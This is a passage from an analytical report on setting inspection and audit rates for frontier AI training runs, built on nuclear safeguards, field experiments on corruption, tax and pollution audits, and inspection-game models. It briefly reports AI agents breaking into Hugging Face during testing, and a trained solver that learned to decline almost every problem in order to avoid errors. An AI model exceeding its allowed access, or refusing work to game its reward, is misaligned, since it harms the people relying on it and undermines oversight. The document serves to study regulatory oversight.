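The match is only approximate. A state that already had plutonium metal might need seven to ten days to convert it, and could finish well before a monthly inspection. The agency can also accept longer intervals where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, because converting the material would require a secret plant. Speed matters in general for the reason Baker gives for AI treaties, which is that harmful defection becomes much more likely unless states can catch defectors quickly and reliably.

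No agreement sets such a clock for AI, and three candidates give different answers.

The length of a run is the easiest to calculate, from the number of chips and the size of the run. To stop a run before it ends, an inspector needs to visit at intervals shorter than the run. For the 100,000-chip cluster, that means at least 13 fixed visits a year.

The time until the developer uses the model is more like the nuclear conversion time, because it ends when harm can begin. If a developer tests a model for 60 days after a 90-day run, inspectors have 150 days to prevent its use. With four random visits a year, the chance of at least one visit in that period is 81 percent, compared with 63 percent during the run alone. But a developer can start using a model internally before training ends, and harm can occur during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has published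 a measured time to first use, and the developer controls when that happens.

Deterrence depends partly on how long evidence of a training run lasts. If records survive for a year after the run ends, a fixed annual visit will always fall while they exist, so a developer that weighs gain against penalty cannot escape detection by choosing when to train. Regulators can make the evidence last longer by requiring developers to keep records, which is probably cheaper than sending more inspectors. However, a visit eleven months after the run can lead to a penalty but comes too late to avert the harm, so the invented regime's assumption that detection prevents all harm would fail. Keeping records longer also does not stop a developer that is willing to pay the penalty.

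To check compliance with a limit on the size of training runs, it would be reasonable to keep records for longer than the interval between inspections and to make that interval no longer than the shortest run of concern. There may be no interval short enough for checking safeguards, because a company can switch off some protections in minutes.

### Permanent presence

As visits become more frequent, the chance that at least one falls during a given training run approaches 100 percent. At the limit, inspectors stay on site continuously, as they did under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They watched the gates around the clock for 13 years, so neither side had to guess when a banned missile might leave.

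Keeping inspectors on site at all times prevents the developer from timing violations to fall between inspections, but it does not help against violations that the inspectors' methods can never reveal. A resident team may also become friendly with the people it watches, or the company may learn exactly what the team looks at.

Cost need not rule out more frequent inspection. In the pollution network, a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling one day in six and $41,000 with daily sampling, so six times the frequency cost about twice as much. Much of the expense is in setting up, and the same is likely true of an inspection team, which first needs clearances, a workspace and access to the company's systems. In the invented regime, by contrast, the cost per inspection rises.

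Instruments can replace some inspectors if the inspected party doesn't control them. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors across the United States for strategic shutdowns by local authorities, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A data centre whose operator can interrupt the logging has the same weakness, so inspectors would need to treat an unexplained gap in the logs as a reason to visit.

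The evaluators now working inside AI companies are not yet permanent in this sense. A team that stays for four months covers any run that overlaps its stay, but if the company knows when the team will leave, it can start a 90-day run the next day and finish it without an inspection.

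## What field and laboratory studies show about raising audit rates

Zou compared days under a pollution calendar that was already in place. In three other studies, researchers changed how often people could expect an audit or inspection of village road projects in Indonesia, tax returns in Denmark and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They chose at random who faced more scrutiny, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the scrutiny.

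### Certain audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of promising to raise the audit rate for village projects from the usual level of about 4 percent to 100 percent. In 2003, 608 villages on Java were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. The government's audit agency promised to audit every project in 283 of the villages. Officials there learned this after the government had awarded the money but before construction began.

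Olken measured theft separately from the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is lost during any construction, so his team built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft.

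In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with it. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the 9.1-point difference on a broader measure that includes culverts and retaining walls meets it. One of Olken's statistical adjustments, which in effect discards part of the sample, lowers the 8.5-point estimate to 4.8 points. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit.

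Even officials who knew that auditors were coming could not account for almost a fifth of the money. Auditors found faults in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. But the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, which could embarrass officials or cost the village head an election. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent in villages where the head faced an election within two years.

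The deterrence threshold gives the same result when findings seldom lead to penalties. If inspectors in the invented regime recognised 80 percent of violations but could prove only 30 percent of those, a violating developer would have a 24 percent chance of being penalised even if every run were inspected. That is just below the 25 percent needed to deter it, and only better evidence or a larger penalty could make inspection a deterrent.

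Some village officials may also have found another way to profit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The average across all households was 30 percent. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation but says the evidence is not definitive. If an AI inspectorate checked only the size of training runs, companies could similarly obey the ceiling but neglect their safeguards.

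The experiment compared only audit rates of 4 percent and 100 percent, so it is less useful for choosing a rate in between. Auditing half the projects might have achieved half of the reduction, or nearly all of it.

### Audit threats and tax returns

The Danish experiment tested more than one audit probability. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. It covered a random sample of 42,784 taxpayers, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that published the working paper. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups a letter threatening an audit.

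People who had been audited reported substantially more income the following year. Kleven and colleagues infer that the audit raised these taxpayers' estimate of the chance of detection. Letters warning of a possible audit also increased reported income, and did so more when they stated a higher probability. This supports announcing an inspection rate in advance, because people responded to the number they read. The results also suggest that a developer that goes years without an inspection may stop believing the published rate.

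The tax authority could check most income without an audit, because employers, banks and other third parties reported it directly. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3 percent for that income and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties reported 95 percent of all income, evasion came to about 2 percent of the total. Kleven and colleagues conclude that low evasion in rich countries has more to do with these reports than with moral reluctance to cheat.

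A cloud provider could fill the employer's role in enforcing a limit on the size of training runs by reporting how much computing each customer used. In the hypothetical regime, if these reports exposed a quarter of violations, they would deter opportunistic developers without any inspections. They would help much less with developers that own their data centres, and hardly at all with skipped safety tests, which leave no trace in a supplier's records.

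### Twice as many factory inspections

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a pollution regulator in Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra inspections, which the regulator was required to assign at random, raised compliance only slightly.

The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* reports that each group had 480 plants. In the year before the experiment, plants received about 1.2 inspections on average, and around 40 percent received fewer than the rules prescribed. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a report came from, so they could not have treated the experimental inspections more leniently on purpose. About 18 percent of plants did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the share was similar in both groups.

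Duflo and colleagues think the effect was weak because the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they inspected half of them less than once a year and may have visited the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on a model of how officials and plants behave, fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the small rise in compliance.

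Plants caught in moderate violation also faced few consequences. According to the regressions in the supplement, the regulator left a plant alone at about 83 percent of the points where it could have acted, and at about 70 percent even when the last reading was more than five times the legal limit. The extra inspections detectably affected the share of plants below the legal limit, but not the share below various multiples of it. One would expect this if some plants just over the limit improved and the worst polluters carried on as before.

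*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research, concludes that better information and incentives would reduce pollution more than frequent inspections would. Many factories already had equipment to limit emissions but too little reason to use it. Similarly, an AI company could have safeguards but too little reason to use them because they slow its work.

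### Random and targeted inspections

The Gujarat result means that two programmes with the same inspection rate can have very different effects. Suppose an AI inspectorate can rank the 40 runs in the invented regime by how suspicious they look, and the ten most suspicious contain, on average, 1.5 of the year's two violations. Inspecting those ten would find an average of 1.2 violations and cost $25 million. Finding as many through random inspections would take 30 inspections and cost $225 million.

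This advantage disappears if developers control what looks suspicious. A factory that pollutes heavily one year probably does so the next, because it still has the same machinery. But a developer that knows the warning signs could keep its violations out of the ten runs that show those signs. Ten targeted inspections would then find nothing, while ten random ones would still have a 20 percent chance of exposing each violation.

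An inspectorate with twenty inspections can examine all ten suspicious runs and draw another ten at random from the remaining 30. A violation in a run that looks innocent then has a 27 percent chance of detection, just above the 25 percent needed to deter opportunistic developers. The random inspections also give the inspectorate a less biased estimate of how common violations are and help it learn whether its warning signs predict them.

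Discretion was useful in Gujarat because officials used it to target the dirtiest plants, but officials could also use it to spare companies they liked. With about a dozen frontier developers, outsiders would find it hard to tell good targeting from favouritism, which is a reason to set at least the random inspections by rule.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

Laboratory games, in which volunteers play inspectors and offenders for small sums, can vary the penalty as well as the inspection rate. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments in which a higher penalty reduced both inspections and offending. Tsebelis had predicted that it would reduce inspections but not offending.

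They attribute the difference to the limits of people's reasoning. An offender who notices the higher penalty, but doesn't work out that inspectors will inspect less because of it, has a simple reason to comply. This helps a regulator that wants to raise fines. The effect may not last with AI developers, which have lawyers, much larger stakes and years to observe the same inspectorate.

AI systems can depart from the predicted behavior in other ways. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor learning alongside it, the solver came to decline almost every problem, which avoided errors but produced nothing useful. Training the two systems together prevented this, and the solver also made fewer errors on a separate set of programming problems. Human developers might respond to heavy enforcement by abandoning permitted research, and a count of violations would not show that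 loss.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also required certain plants to hire private auditors. During the inspection experiment, the same economists tested a different way of paying these auditors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) describes the two-year trial, which involved 473 plants. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies checked the auditors' work.

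Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The reform made their reports more accurate, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the reform combined random assignment, central payment and the checks, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

An auditor who finds a violation but does not report it lowers the effective detection probability. Suppose auditors in the invented regime recognise 80 percent of violations and report a fraction *t* of those they recognise. The deterrence threshold becomes

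*q*\* = 0.3125 / *t*.

If auditors report half of what they find, deterring evasion requires inspecting 62.5 percent of runs, and the cost rises from $39 million to $156 million. If they report less than 31.25 percent, no inspection rate deters evasion. Paying auditors differently could therefore save more than $100 million in inspections, or make deterrence possible where more inspections would not.

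The Illinois Act lets developers hire their own auditors, a practice that Gujarat's reform ended. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the developer, even though this year's fee can't depend on the findings. Illinois could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. But because there are few qualified auditors, the same teams would often return to the same companies and could become dependent on them again.

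A central payer still has to decide what to reward. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) mentions earlier research on how governments can keep high-quality auditors in business. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this question with a model in which AI companies adjust their behavior to their auditor's effort. It warns against paying auditors only for the violations they catch, and proposes paying them routinely but withholding the reward when they miss a violation they should have found.

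In the invented regime, suppose every run is audited, and that careful auditors find 80 percent of violations while careless ones find 20 percent. Developers know which kind of auditor they have and evade when the chance of detection is below 25 percent, so they comply under careful auditors and evade under careless ones. If auditors receive a bounty of $10 million per catch, a careless auditor earns an average of $2 million per run, while a careful one earns nothing because there are no violations to find.

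The government could instead pay $10 million per audit and withhold the fee if a later check reveals a missed violation. A careful auditor would keep the whole fee. If later checks expose half of the violations that a careless auditor misses, the careless auditor would lose the fee 40 percent of the time and earn $6 million on average, so being careful would be worth an extra $4 million per run. In Agarwal and colleagues' game, by contrast, a larger reward for catches improved behavior, but the solver faced a single auditor and could not sort careful auditors from careless ones.

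### How much applies to AI training

Outside audits of AI companies have barely begun, so researchers have had little chance to measure how developers respond to them. None of the field experiments described here involved AI developers.

A similar experiment with frontier developers would also take a very long time. If a higher inspection rate halved evasion from 5 to 2.5 percent, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 900 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. At 40 runs a year in total, that would take 45 years, even if they could observe every violation. It would take longer still because runs at the same company aren't independent. It would also be hard to keep inspections in one group from affecting behavior in the other. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials in one village might expect auditors who were visiting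 the next, and a dozen AI companies would hear about one another's inspections.

The size of the effects probably doesn't transfer either. Missing money, undeclared income and pollution were common enough to measure, and reducing them on average was useful. When a rare violation could cause a catastrophe, the average matters less than the few developers that continue to evade. Olken's audits reduced theft from road projects by about 30 percent, but a similar reduction in evasion would be a poor result if the aim is to prevent the release of a dangerous model. However, frontier developers have more to lose than village officials, so large fines or a ban on releasing a model might deter them more.

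The findings about auditors' incentives and weak penalties apply more directly, because the same arrangements exist or could arise in AI regulation. An inspectorate could also test whether closer scrutiny reduces common faults, such as incomplete training records. If 40 percent of runs had such faults and closer scrutiny halved that share, about 160 independent runs would be enough to detect the change, which would take four years in the invented regime. The experiment would show how companies respond when inspectors pay more attention to record-keeping, but a company that tidies its records for inspectors might still hide a forbidden run.

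## Setting a rate when evaders and their motives are both unknown

No experiment has measured how frontier developers respond to inspections, so a regulator needs an inspection rate that works for many kinds of developer. The regulator can't calculate the deterrence threshold because it doesn't know how much a developer would gain by breaking the rule. It also doesn't know whether some developers would break the rule no matter how often it inspects. Info-gap analysis can deal with the first problem if the regulator applies it to the gain instead of the evasion rate, because the gain from an undetected violation doesn't change with the inspection rate, as the evasion rate does.

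### The largest gain that a rate deters

A violation stops paying when the gain *G* is no larger than *dq*(*G* + *F*), where *F* is the penalty. Solving for *G* gives the largest gain that an inspection rate deters:

*G*max = *dqF* / (1 − *dq*).

| Inspection rate | Chance of detection, *dq* | Largest gain deterred | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.25% | 25% | $50 million | $39 million |
| 50% | 40% | $100 million | $100 million |
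| 75% | 60% | $225 million | $225 million |
| 100% | 80% | $600 million | $400 million |

Suppose the regulator estimates the gain at $50 million. An inspection rate of 31.25 percent works only if the true gain is no higher. At 50 percent, the true gain can be twice the estimate, and at 75 percent it can be four and a half times the estimate. The regulator doesn't need to name a tolerable loss, because it only requires the developer to comply.

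Sniedovich's objection to poor estimates matters little here, because a higher inspection rate deters evasion at every level of gain that a lower rate does. For the same reason, more inspections are always better under this analysis, so it can't be used by itself to set a rate. The regulator has to decide how large a gain from evasion it wants to deter.

Later inspections add more deterrence than earlier ones. The thirteenth inspection raises the largest deterred gain by about $5 million and costs $6 million, while the fortieth raises it by $68 million and costs $20 million. But even inspecting every run fails to deter gains above $600 million. To deter larger gains, the regulator needs better detection or larger penalties. If every run were inspected, raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the limit to $1.35 billion, and doubling the penalty instead would increase it to $1.2 billion.

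Gains of that size are plausible. If a company with annual revenue of $20 billion skipped a safety procedure to release a model early and earned two extra weeks of revenue, it would take in about $770 million before costs. Even if every run were inspected and *d* were 0.8, the top Illinois fine of $3 million would deter only gains of up to $12 million.

Misjudging the penalty matters as much as misjudging the gain. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) note that inspectors can often estimate these payoffs only very roughly or not at all, but that in many models only the ratio between gain and loss matters. In the invented regime, inspecting half the runs deters a developer whose gain from evasion is at most two-thirds of the penalty it expects. If the developer expects a court to halve the fine, the same inspections deter evasion worth up to $50 million to it, instead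 of $100 million.

A penalty proportional to the gain would make the size of the gain irrelevant. If a caught developer loses its gain and pays a further *a* times that amount, the threshold is

*q*\* = 1 / (*d*(1 + *a*)).

At *a* = 5 and *d* = 0.8, nine inspections a year deter a violation of any size. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions a real penalty of this type, a Chinese fine of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. Such a fine would be harder to apply to AI, because a skipped safety test, unlike an export, has no invoice on which to base the amount. Fines are also limited by what a company can pay.

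The detection probability may be wrong too. Suppose the true gain is higher than $50 million and the true *d* is lower than 0.8, both by the same percentage. Inspecting half the runs then withstands an error of only 26 percent, compared with 100 percent when *d* is certain. Inspecting every run withstands an error of 57 percent. With detection this uncertain, the regulator would often gain more from measuring *d* than from adding inspections.

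### Adding determined evaders

A determined evader breaks the rule whatever the inspection rate, because it values the result more than any penalty or doesn't believe that inspectors will catch it. Inspections can still avert harm by finding its violations. Let *h* now be the highest share of runs in which determined evaders might break the rule. If the regulator also deters opportunistic developers, the evasion rate is at most *h*. Without the need for deterrence, the minimax rate would be 20*h*, as before. If that rate is too low to deter opportunists, the regulator should stop at the lowest rate that does, since going further costs more than it saves. The minimax rate is therefore

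*q* = max(*q*robust, 20*h*), up to a limit of 100 percent,

where *q*robust is the deterrence threshold for the largest gain the regulator wants to deter. The two rates don't add up, because the same random inspection both deters opportunists and finds determined evaders' violations.

With gains of up to $100 million and *h* = 1 percent, the threshold is 50 percent and 20*h* is 20 percent, so the regulator inspects half the runs. The worst-case loss is $5.5 million per run, or $220 million a year. Inspections cost $100 million of that, and the other $120 million is harm from determined evaders' violations that inspectors miss. Determined evaders would raise the inspection rate only if their share exceeded 2.5 percent, or one violation a year.

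Opportunists with gains above the chosen bound also evade, so the regulator has to count them in *h*. If they conducted another 3 percent of runs, *h* would be 4 percent and the inspection rate would be 80 percent. That rate would deter opportunists who stand to gain up to $267 million, so some of them might comply.

### When deterrence costs more than it saves

The formula assumes the regulator wants to deter opportunists, but deterrence may not be worthwhile if there are very few of them. Suppose determined evaders violate in 1 percent of runs, and opportunists with gains of $100 million would add one violation every twenty years. Inspecting half the runs prevents the extra violation, and the total loss is $220 million a year. Giving up on deterrence and inspecting 22.5 percent of runs reduces the loss to $205 million a year.

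The next table shows how common opportunistic violations would have to be for deterring them to be worthwhile, again assuming that determined evaders account for 1 percent of runs.

| Gain to deter | Inspection rate | Smallest opportunistic share worth deterring | Violations prevented at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 31.25% | 0.03% of runs | About one in 80 years |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.22% | About one in 11 years |
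| $225 million | 75% | 0.78% | About one in 3 years |
| $600 million | 100% | 1.85% | About three in 4 years |

A regulator is unlikely to know the opportunistic share to within a fraction of a percent, so it should compare the costs of erring in each direction. If there are no opportunists, inspecting half the runs instead of a fifth wastes $36 million a year. If opportunists conduct a quarter of the runs, inspecting a fifth instead of half adds more than $4 billion to the yearly loss. Inspecting half the runs, which deters gains of $100 million, is therefore the safer choice unless the regulator has strong evidence that nobody would respond to incentives. The case for inspecting every run to deter gains of nearly $600 million is weaker, because there would have to be several such violations a decade to justify it.

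These figures use $500 million as the harm from a violation. A larger harm would make deterrence worthwhile for even rarer violations.

### Models of audits with unknown motives

#### Unknown payoffs

Inspector leadership assumes that the inspector can announce its strategy in advance and the developer cannot, but a powerful developer might be able to. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) assumed that the other side, having promised to comply, could not openly threaten to break its promise. However, a state could threaten to leave a treaty, and a company could threaten to move its training abroad. Announcing a rate would then start a negotiation.

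Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir extended inspector leadership to incomplete information in 1991. In game theory, incomplete information usually means that a player knows its opponent's possible payoffs and their probabilities, but not which payoffs are real. In the invented regime, suppose opportunists conduct ten runs a year and all stand to gain the same amount, probably $50 million but possibly $200 million. Thirteen inspections deter them if the gain is $50 million, and 29 deter them in either case. The 16 extra inspections cost $168 million, but if the gain is $200 million they prevent $3.7 billion in harm. They are therefore worth the money if the chance of the higher gain is above about 5 percent. This approach minimizes the average loss, but it depends on a probability that a new regulator would have to guess.

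Some models of security games avoid that guess by using a range for each of the attacker's payoffs and having the defender plan for the worst value in it. If the gain from violating in the 20 poorly documented runs were between $50 million and $100 million, the inspector would plan for $100 million. At *d* = 0.4, deterring that gain means examining all 20. This would deter violations for any gain in the range, but the inspector has to trust that the gain is no higher than $100 million.

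Avenhaus and Krieger found that an inspector can sometimes choose the timing of inspections without knowing the payoffs. In one of their models, a site has a thorough check at the end of each year, which always finds a violation, and one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspector should choose these three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation then lasts 5.5 months on average before detection, whether it begins at the start of the first, second or third quarter. The operator complies if the sanction exceeds 11/6 of what a violation earns in a quarter, but the inspector can use the same probabilities whether or not the sanction is that large. The number of visits is fixed in this model, and a regulator still needs to know something about the payoffs to choose that number.

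#### An unknown mix of companies

Das and colleagues study an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves, such as a benefits office that cannot verify every applicant's savings. The agency announces an audit probability for each possible report. If more than one pattern of honest and false reports is stable, they assume the one that is worst for the agency. Their method finds audit probabilities that bring the agency as close as it wants to the best achievable result.

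The agency cannot always reach the best result exactly. In the paper's example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2, and a false claim costs the applicant 4 if the agency audits it. If the agency audits fewer than a quarter of claims for the higher payment, everyone claims it, and if it audits more than a quarter, everyone is honest. At exactly a quarter, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent and might all lie, which would give the agency a payoff of 0.25. With slightly more audits, the payoff is almost 1.9. In the invented regime, a developer that would gain exactly $100 million from evasion is also indifferent at twenty inspections. A twenty-first inspection costs $10 million and gives the developer a reason to comply.

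The agency can also learn an audit policy without knowing how many applicants of each type there are, even if the mix changes every round. It tries different policies and uses the more successful ones more often. Its average payoff eventually comes close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. But halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds, and the agency has to observe its total payoff in every round, including losses from lies it missed. An AI regulator could not learn this way if it had one round a year and could not see undetected violations. It would also have to try inspection rates low enough to invite evasion.

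Das and colleagues assume that the agency knows all the payments and penalties, that every audit exposes a false report, and that anyone sure of being audited would be deterred. Inspections in the invented regime are less reliable, and even the certainty of inspection would not deter someone who stood to gain more than $600 million. Another result from Das and colleagues may still be useful to AI regulators. If penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments, an agency that knows the mix of applicants can do as well with the best fixed policy as it can by adjusting its audit probabilities after seeing the reports.

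#### Companies that reveal their own type

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licensing scheme that gives providers a reason to reveal whether they comply. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that lets it earn more if its model does well on the regulator's tests. The regulator doesn't know how the model behaves, but it designs the licences so that a non-compliant provider expects to earn no more than the fee and stays out. A compliant provider expects a profit and enters.

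In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and the most a provider can earn is 250. If a licence paid 250 for passing a test and nothing for failing, the regulator could let a non-compliant model pass at most 6 percent of the time, because at that rate the expected payout equals the fee. The regulator therefore has to know the highest possible revenue, just as it has to bound the gain when setting an inspection rate. If revenue could reach 2,500, even a 1 percent chance of passing would be worth more than the fee.

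Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist only if the set of forbidden test results is closed and convex, which they call a credal set. Convexity means that any random mixture of forbidden behaviors is also forbidden. Otherwise, a provider could make its combined results look acceptable by switching at random between bad models. Suppose a test has three outcomes and the regulator bans three models. Each model produces one outcome 30 percent of the time and the other two 35 percent of the time each, and the less frequent outcome is different for each model. A provider that uses the three models equally often produces each outcome a third of the time, which doesn't match any of the banned patterns.

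Rules with several requirements often fail this condition, because a mixture of one model that fails the first requirement and another that fails the second may satisfy both. The regulator can also ban all mixtures, but this will exclude some providers that comply. The result also assumes that providers are rational and know how their models behave, so it offers no protection against determined evaders. It concerns what a test can separate and doesn't determine how often to inspect.

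#### One rate or several

Different companies may need different rates. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a principal that cannot use payments or fines and doesn't know how efficient an agent is. If the principal can fully commit to a policy, it leaves efficient agents uninspected, inspects intermediate ones with some probability and excludes inefficient ones. It also rewards intermediate agents when inspection confirms their reports.

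Suppose the regulator in the invented regime can show that half the runs belong to developers with gains of at most $50 million, and half to developers with gains of up to $225 million. Inspecting 31 percent of the first group's runs and 75 percent of the second's costs about $113 million a year, while inspecting 75 percent of all runs costs $225 million.

Companies would object to unequal treatment, as states do. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that a single detection probability can represent one state's incentives, but not those of several states with different incentives. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to use a single probability for all states anyway. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem." A regulator that applies one rate to everyone has to base it on the developer with the most to gain from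 evasion, and pay for extra inspections of the others.

### A procedure for setting the rate

| Step | Result in the invented regime |
|---|---|
| 1. Bound the developers' gains | $100 million |
| 2. Measure *d* with planted violations | 0.8 |
| 3. Calculate the deterrence floor | 50%, raised to 21 runs |
| 4. Check the rate for determined evaders | 20% at *h* = 1%, so the floor applies |
| 5. Reserve resources for tips and undeclared runs | Three inspections and a search programme |
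| 6. Randomise | Each run has a 52.5% chance of inspection |
| 7. Publish the rate | 52.5% |
| 8. Fix the rules for changing it | Clean results cannot lower the floor |

The regulator can bound the gain from a violation by estimating what a developer would save or earn from each kind, including revenue from an earlier release. It should use the largest credible estimate. If no inspection rate would deter a violation worth that much, the regulator should ask the legislature for larger penalties before it hires more inspectors.

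The deterrence floor depends heavily on *d*. If inspectors find 24 of 30 planted violations, the true *d* could be as low as 0.6, and a cautious regulator would need 27 inspections to deter gains of $100 million. If they find 96 of 120, the lower limit for *d* is about 0.72, and 23 inspections are enough. The extra 90 tests would save about $50 million a year in inspection costs. The table uses 0.8 to match the rest of the example, but a real programme should start from the lower limit.

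The tests should also include clean records, because false accusations make compliance less attractive. Avenhaus and Okada include this effect in their leadership model. If inspectors wrongly accused 5 percent of the compliant developers they examined, and each of those accused paid the full $150 million, the threshold for a gain of $100 million would rise from 50 to 52 percent. If they wrongly accused 20 percent, it would rise to 59 percent.

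The regulator should reserve some inspections for tips from employees or other companies and keep them separate from the 21 random ones, because a developer that gives nobody a reason to report it faces only the random inspections. The 24th inspection in a year costs about $12 million, and inspecting a run that contains a violation averts $400 million in harm on average. A tip is therefore worth following if it makes a violation at least 3 percent likely. The regulator can use any reserved inspections left at the end of the year for extra random ones.

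The search for undeclared runs can limit what the other inspections achieve. If hiding a run costs $30 million, as before, a search that succeeds 10 percent of the time deters only gains of up to $50 million. Going from 13 to 21 inspections would cost $68 million and deter nobody who can hide a run for $30 million. To deter gains of $100 million, the search would have to succeed 28 percent of the time. The regulator should therefore check whether the money would be better spent on the search before it adds those inspections.

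If each run is drawn separately, with a 52.5 percent chance of inspection, developers cannot count how many inspections remain. The number of random inspections would fall between 15 and 27 in most years. Because the cost rises with the square of the number of inspections, this variation adds about $2.5 million to the average yearly bill. With the reserve for tips, the programme would cost about $146 million a year, not counting the search.

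Publishing the inspection rate deters evasion only if developers believe it. A regulator could use a public source of random numbers to choose which runs to inspect and report the results after each inspection, so that outsiders could check that it had followed the draw.

The rules for changing the rate should separate evidence about incentives from evidence about determined evaders. New information about gains, penalties or *d* can move the floor in either direction. For example, if inspectors find a violation worth $150 million, the floor should rise to 62.5 percent. If the legislature then doubles the penalty, the floor could fall to 31.25 percent, but the regulator should wait until courts have imposed the larger fines.

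Clean results are evidence only about developers that would evade even at the current inspection rate. A regulator that began with *h* = 5 percent would inspect every run. After about four clean years, it could rule out a share above 2.5 percent with 95 percent confidence and lower the rate to the deterrence floor. Further clean years would not justify a rate below the floor, because opportunists are expected to comply at the floor anyway.

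### Common mistakes

The most expensive mistake is to cut the rate below the floor after a run of clean results. Suppose the regulator reduces its random inspections from 21 to 12. It saves $74 million a year, but if opportunists conduct a quarter of the runs, they all begin to evade and cause about $3.8 billion in undetected harm in a single year, which is more than fifty years of savings. Inspectors would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of that year's ten violations, so the regulator would probably notice its mistake, but most of the harm would already have happened.

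An auditor who judged the programme only by the violations it finds would recommend the same cut in inspections. If only determined evaders break the rule, and they do so in 1 percent of runs, a random inspection averts $4 million in harm on average, but the twenty-first inspection costs $10 million. This calculation leaves out the violations that opportunists would commit if the regulator made the cut.

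Another error is to plan for the average gain. Suppose nine of the ten opportunistic runs offer a gain of $50 million and the tenth offers $100 million. The average is $55 million, and 14 inspections would deter evasion at that gain. The developer with the larger gain would still evade and cause $360 million in undetected harm a year on average. Seven more inspections, costing $61 million, would deter it.

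Regulators can also fall below the floor if they count targeted inspections towards it. If 11 of the 21 inspections went to runs that looked suspicious, a violation in any other run would have about a 28 percent chance of detection, below the 40 percent needed to deter a gain of $100 million.
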